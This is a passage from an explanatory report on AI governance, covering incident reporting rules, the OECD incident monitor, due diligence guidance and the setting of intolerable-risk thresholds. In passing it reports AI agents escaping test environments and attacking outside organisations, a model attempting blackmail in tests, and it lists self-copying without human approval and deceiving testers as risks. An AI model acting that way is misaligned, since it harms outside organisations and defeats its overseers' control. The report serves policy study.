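National rules differ on both points. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China requires companies to report illegal content, while the EU's rules concern serious incidents. American states have since added their own rules. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company that sent both states an identical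 report within California's deadline could still miss New York's.

If the clock had started on the day of the Philadelphia tip, California's 15-day limit would have ended on 2 August and a 72-hour limit on 21 July. But neither law would probably have helped the police, because both are meant for much graver dangers and require a report to the state rather than to the organisation affected.

Another gap concerns when one government should tell another about an incident. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination. The channel that the United States and China announced in September also lacks such criteria. In early December, the OECD's monitor carried an entry on the European Commission's preparations to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic,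 whose AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. The Commission aims, among other things, to establish how much harm occurred in the EU. A shared reporting form would make that harm easier to record, but European officials would still depend on the companies or the American authorities to tell them what happened.

### Use of the framework and the monitor

Perset and colleagues (2025) encouraged national authorities to test the framework, but the OECD has not named a country that uses it. The OECD itself is the clearest user, applying some of the criteria to entries in its monitor.

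The monitor does not yet accept reports from the public. The OECD promised in October 2023 that it would, but in early December 2026 its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still described an open submission process as "currently being developed". Because of the delay, the OECD still has not tested the form on public submissions as planned, more than a year and a half after publishing it.

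For now, the monitor relies on news articles. A commercial service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. Another model writes the summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. By December 2026 the monitor, still labelled a beta version, had about 19,660 entries.

Some of the monitor's classifications conflict with the OECD's own definitions. In one case, bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped a fraudster from using AI-generated pictures to take an elderly man's money. The case is listed as an incident, but its entry describes the harm as "narrowly averted", which makes it a hazard under the 2024 definitions. The monitor also has two entries for a single fall in the price of Bitcoin in December 2026.

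The larger problem is that the monitor counts only events that reach the press. The OECD expert group's page, *AI Incidents*, describes an "exponential increase" in incidents, but some of that growth may come from more reporting about AI. On the monitor's front page, the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is more careful, sorting reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage. This shows which dangers journalists are writing about, but not how often they occur. The Philadelphia tip could not have entered the monitor through the news until October, and it might never have appeared there if Anthropic had kept quiet.

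## Managing AI risk and setting limits on it

Incident reports help governments learn from AI failures. The Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, the other OECD group on Newman's profile, works on what companies should do before failures happen. Its publications explain how to look for risks and respond to them, but mostly leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Newman and colleagues at Berkeley took up that question.

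### One process under many names

A company that sells AI in several countries may have to follow risk-management frameworks from the EU, the US agency NIST, the standards body ISO and others. In an early description of the expert group, the OECD warned that incompatible frameworks would make trustworthy AI more expensive and rules harder to enforce. The group planned to compare the frameworks, turn the results into good practice for companies and build an online tool for navigating them.

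The OECD published the comparison in November 2023 as *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*. The paper found that all the frameworks it analysed follow a similar process and that some of their elements are functionally equivalent. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* divides this process into four steps: define the system and its context, assess the risks, treat them, and govern the whole effort through monitoring and company culture.

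"Functionally equivalent" means that two frameworks require the same work under different names. The early search for places where an AI system could do harm is called "identify" in OECD guidance, "map" in NIST's framework and "scoping" in ISO's general risk standard. A company can therefore do the work once and describe it to each regulator in the terms that regulator uses. This makes interoperability easier to achieve than common rules, but it achieves less, because two regulators can require the same steps and still reach opposite decisions about the same product.

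The paper's abstract names no individual experts, and the earliest dated record of Newman in the group is from ten months later. It is unclear whether she contributed to the paper.

### The six steps of due diligence

The group's work also led to the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two OECD committees approved in January 2026. Due diligence is the process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and remedies harms linked to its business. According to the OECD (2026), the guidance rests on the work of the expert group, which has over 100 members from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society. It asks companies to take six steps:

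1. Make responsible conduct part of company policy and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce those harms.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Tell the public and affected people what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help others provide one, where the company caused or contributed to harm.

How much a company must do depends on its involvement in the harm. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a company sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and chat messages. A customer reportedly fined for unlawful union busting uses the software to dismiss employees it suspects of organising. The seller has contributed to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to hurt workers, the software lacked safeguards, and the customer's record was a warning sign. If a university obtained the software for a study and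 then secretly used it to monitor its own staff, the seller would not have contributed to the harm, because it had no good reason to expect that use.

Companies can rarely deal with every risk at once, so under the guidance they should rank risks by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. If one risk is unlikely but grave and another is common but mild, the company should monitor both and respond to the one it considers more significant.

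The guidance comes closest to setting a limit when it says developers should responsibly stop development and deployment if significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring. It also says a developer that doubts it can train a safe model at the planned size could train a smaller or weaker one. But the guidance is voluntary and gives no measurable threshold for applying either recommendation.

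The OECD's work adds most to existing frameworks on remedies. The OECD matches each step to those frameworks, and lists 17 with provisions on stopping and preventing harm but only seven with provisions on remedy. NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act are not among the seven.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, considers the guidance useful but was disappointed that it does not identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD avoided tying the guidance to a fixed set of risks so that it would not go out of date. That aim is reasonable, but this approach makes it easier for a company to overlook risks it does not want to find.

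Newman's only documented connection to the guidance is her membership in the expert group. Its foreword does not list the group's individual members, and none of the 41 works in its reference list is a Berkeley guide.

### The Seoul commitments

A different approach is to agree in advance on when to stop. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Twenty-seven countries and the EU said they would also define such thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) saw the governments' announcement as a sign that they wanted to challenge limits companies set for themselves.

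The words "unless adequately mitigated" allow a company to release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards are good enough, so a dispute about the threshold can become one about the safeguards.

Thresholds can also measure quite different things. The definitions below come from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025).

| Type | What it measures | Example |
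|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | The computing resources used to train a model | The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, and which safeguards would be adequate | A model that can help with a serious cyberattack needs stronger protection against misuse |
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm | Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures per flight-hour |
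| Red line | An ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | A model copies itself without human approval |

### The Berkeley paper on intolerable risk

Newman is listed last among the five authors on the paper by Raman and colleagues, which Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February 2025. It is not an OECD product. The paper defines intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality or the economy, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Such harm could come from deliberate misuse, a system failure or an unintended chain of events.

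A draft from November 2024 had covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After a workshop and comments from outside experts, the authors added slower harms such as large-scale discrimination and job losses. The final version covers eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- models acting without human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
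- deception
- toxic content, including sexual images of children
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

Raman and colleagues argue that companies concentrate on spectacular dangers and so avoid responsibility for harms that build up gradually. The broader definition corrects this but makes international agreement harder. Most governments would call a biological attack intolerable, but they disagree about which changes in social values are unwelcome.

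The paper gives principles for setting a limit when the evidence is poor. One is to leave a margin of safety, so a developer that cannot measure a dangerous ability precisely should act well before its best estimate reaches the danger point.

Another approach is to compare the model with a suitable base case, to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. For a biological weapon, the base case might be what someone could achieve with textbooks and a search engine. The choice of base case can decide the result. If a developer compares each model only with the previous one, every increase may look minimal even as the total grows large.

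Developers should also estimate both the likelihood and the severity of an outcome. The paper recommends mapping one against the other, and adding qualitative judgement where numbers are unreliable. Multiplying the two is not enough, because a one-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths and the certainty of ten deaths both give an expected toll of ten, but few governments would treat them alike.

Raman and colleagues want many stakeholders to set thresholds together. They also favour "affirmative safety", under which developers have to show that a model is safe. A regulator would then not need to prove that a model is dangerous, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence.

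Newman and her co-authors prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds and would err on the side of safety, because some harms are irreversible and companies will keep releasing models while researchers improve their measurements. A rough limit will sometimes block a harmless and useful model. This is easier to accept if every developer faces the same limit, since otherwise a cautious company loses business to a less cautious one. Newman's case for international coordination therefore matters more for rough thresholds than for precise ones.

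### Misinformation as a test case

Raman and colleagues apply their principles to three cases: weapons, models that deceive the people testing them, and AI-generated misinformation. Misinformation is their example of a systemic risk, one that comes from widespread use rather than a single attack. They think it is already undermining social trust, though arguably not yet to an intolerable degree.

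An invented example shows how the principles could work here. Suppose that false claims about where and when to vote reach 2% of a country's voters, and that a new model would probably raise this to 3%. Officials, researchers and civil society groups have agreed that 5% would be intolerable, because enough people might miss the vote to change a close result. The estimates are poor, and the true figure could be twice as high, so a margin of safety lowers the limit to 2.5%. The expected 3% exceeds this limit, so the developer would have to add safeguards or delay the release.

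The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world without the model, the model causes another 1% of voters to see a false claim. But if the baseline includes rival models that can already write the same claims, the new model may add almost nothing. Ten developers could each truthfully make that argument even as their models together pushed the figure past 5%.

Some misinformation is certain, so the difficulty is deciding when its effects become severe, whereas the main uncertainty about a biological attack, which is improbable but catastrophic, is whether it will happen. Developers also cannot test a model's effect on an election in a laboratory, and much of that effect depends on social media companies they do not control. A threshold for one model therefore does little against misinformation unless somebody also monitors the total. National election authorities could do some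 of this monitoring, but they would need information from developers and platforms abroad.

### What experts told the OECD

The OECD began its own work on thresholds before the Berkeley paper appeared. From July to October 2024 it ran an online public consultation with 45 participants. In a survey that September and October, experts rated how far they agreed with 98 statements. Six people wrote the resulting white paper, published in August 2025, and three of them work at the OECD.

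Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take their survey, 268 from the OECD's expert network and 111 outside AI researchers, and 166 took part. Among those who gave their background, academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and about a quarter, but 61% came from the United States, Britain or France. The survey is therefore better evidence of what Western specialists think than of what a worldwide agreement could contain.

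The scores run from −2, strong disagreement, to +2, strong agreement.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should account for uncertainty | 1.38 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
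| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

These answers support several of the Berkeley principles and Newman's broader case for coordination. But the survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied they are suitable.

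The experts disagreed most about computing power. Regulators can measure it easily, even before a model is finished, but it is only a rough guide to risk. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. In the consultation, 26 participants wanted compute thresholds to be used alongside other kinds. Survey respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

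Respondents disagreed about using compute to pick out models for closer examination. Those from business leaned slightly against it (−0.17), while others favoured it (0.79). Only about 25 respondents came from business, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is unsurprising, since companies would bear the cost of the extra examination.

Newman is not among the 54 respondents who agreed to be named, but she may be among the 111 who stayed anonymous. Her name is not on the list of consultation participants either, though two entries are anonymous.

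The white paper cites the Berkeley paper as part of the emerging research on thresholds. This citation is a documented link between Newman's writing and work by OECD staff, but the Berkeley paper cannot have shaped the survey's questions because the survey closed before the first Berkeley draft came out. The survey and the paper are not fully independent, however, since people such as Owen Larter and Richard Mallah took part in both the survey and the Berkeley consultations.

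### Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought together AI companies, researchers, EU officials, and specialists from aviation and nuclear power. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely. Participants asked whether AI could have a similar limit.

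Some objected that AI lacks the necessary data. Frontier models are new and change constantly, so there are few past incidents to count. They also have so many uses that nobody can list all the ways they might fail. Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

The reply shows that an industry can start to debate a limit before it has a long accident record, but not that it can tell whether it is meeting the limit. Even an aircraft manufacturer cannot confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight-hours by test flights alone, since it would need about three billion flight-hours without a failure to be 95% confident. Engineers instead estimate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and how those parts interact. Reactor designers can do the same with pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the components of a language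 model.

AI developers can still set limits on capabilities they can test for, such as helping novices plan an attack. Translating a test result into a probability of harm is difficult, and participants in Paris noted that developers do this in different ways. The participants also warned that precise numbers can hide value judgements. There is no purely technical way to decide how safe is safe enough, which is a good reason to involve people outside the companies.

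### The case for saying no

By June 2025, Newman thought the matter had become urgent. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, an article for the website Tech Policy Press, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued that models were approaching the companies' own risk thresholds. Google had reported in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, and that a later version might reach the full threshold within months. Anthropic had added security measures when it released Claude Opus 4. In tests, that model had attempted blackmail and had been better able to help with parts of acquiring a biological weapon.

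Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosures but found it "chilling" that Google alone decided where its threshold lay, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They pointed out that food and drug manufacturers do not have the final word on the safety of their own products, and argued that governments, universities, standards bodies and civil society groups should therefore help to set AI thresholds as well as check them. They doubted that industry associations could fill this role, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. They also wrote that if a model came close to an intolerable risk, response plans had to include refusing to release it.

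The experts in the OECD survey largely shared the worry about self-regulation but were less certain about an automatic refusal. Asked whether unreliable risk estimates were a reason not to make risk thresholds a strict rule, they gave answers that averaged exactly zero. They were more willing to support a pause when a model crossed a red line (1.27) or reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards (0.83). Newman's proposal is therefore more persuasive when a test can show that a model has a particular dangerous ability than when the limit depends on an estimated probability.

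The comparison with medicines is also limited because a drug regulator can keep a product out of its own market, but once a developer anywhere publishes a model for download, people in other countries can use it, whatever their regulators decided. A national power to block AI models would protect the public much better if the other countries with leading developers had one too.

An international threshold would go further than separate national powers. It would need a common test, access for independent evaluators and a duty on every leading developer to stop at the same point. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agree to set thresholds that can be assessed, but each company can choose its own.
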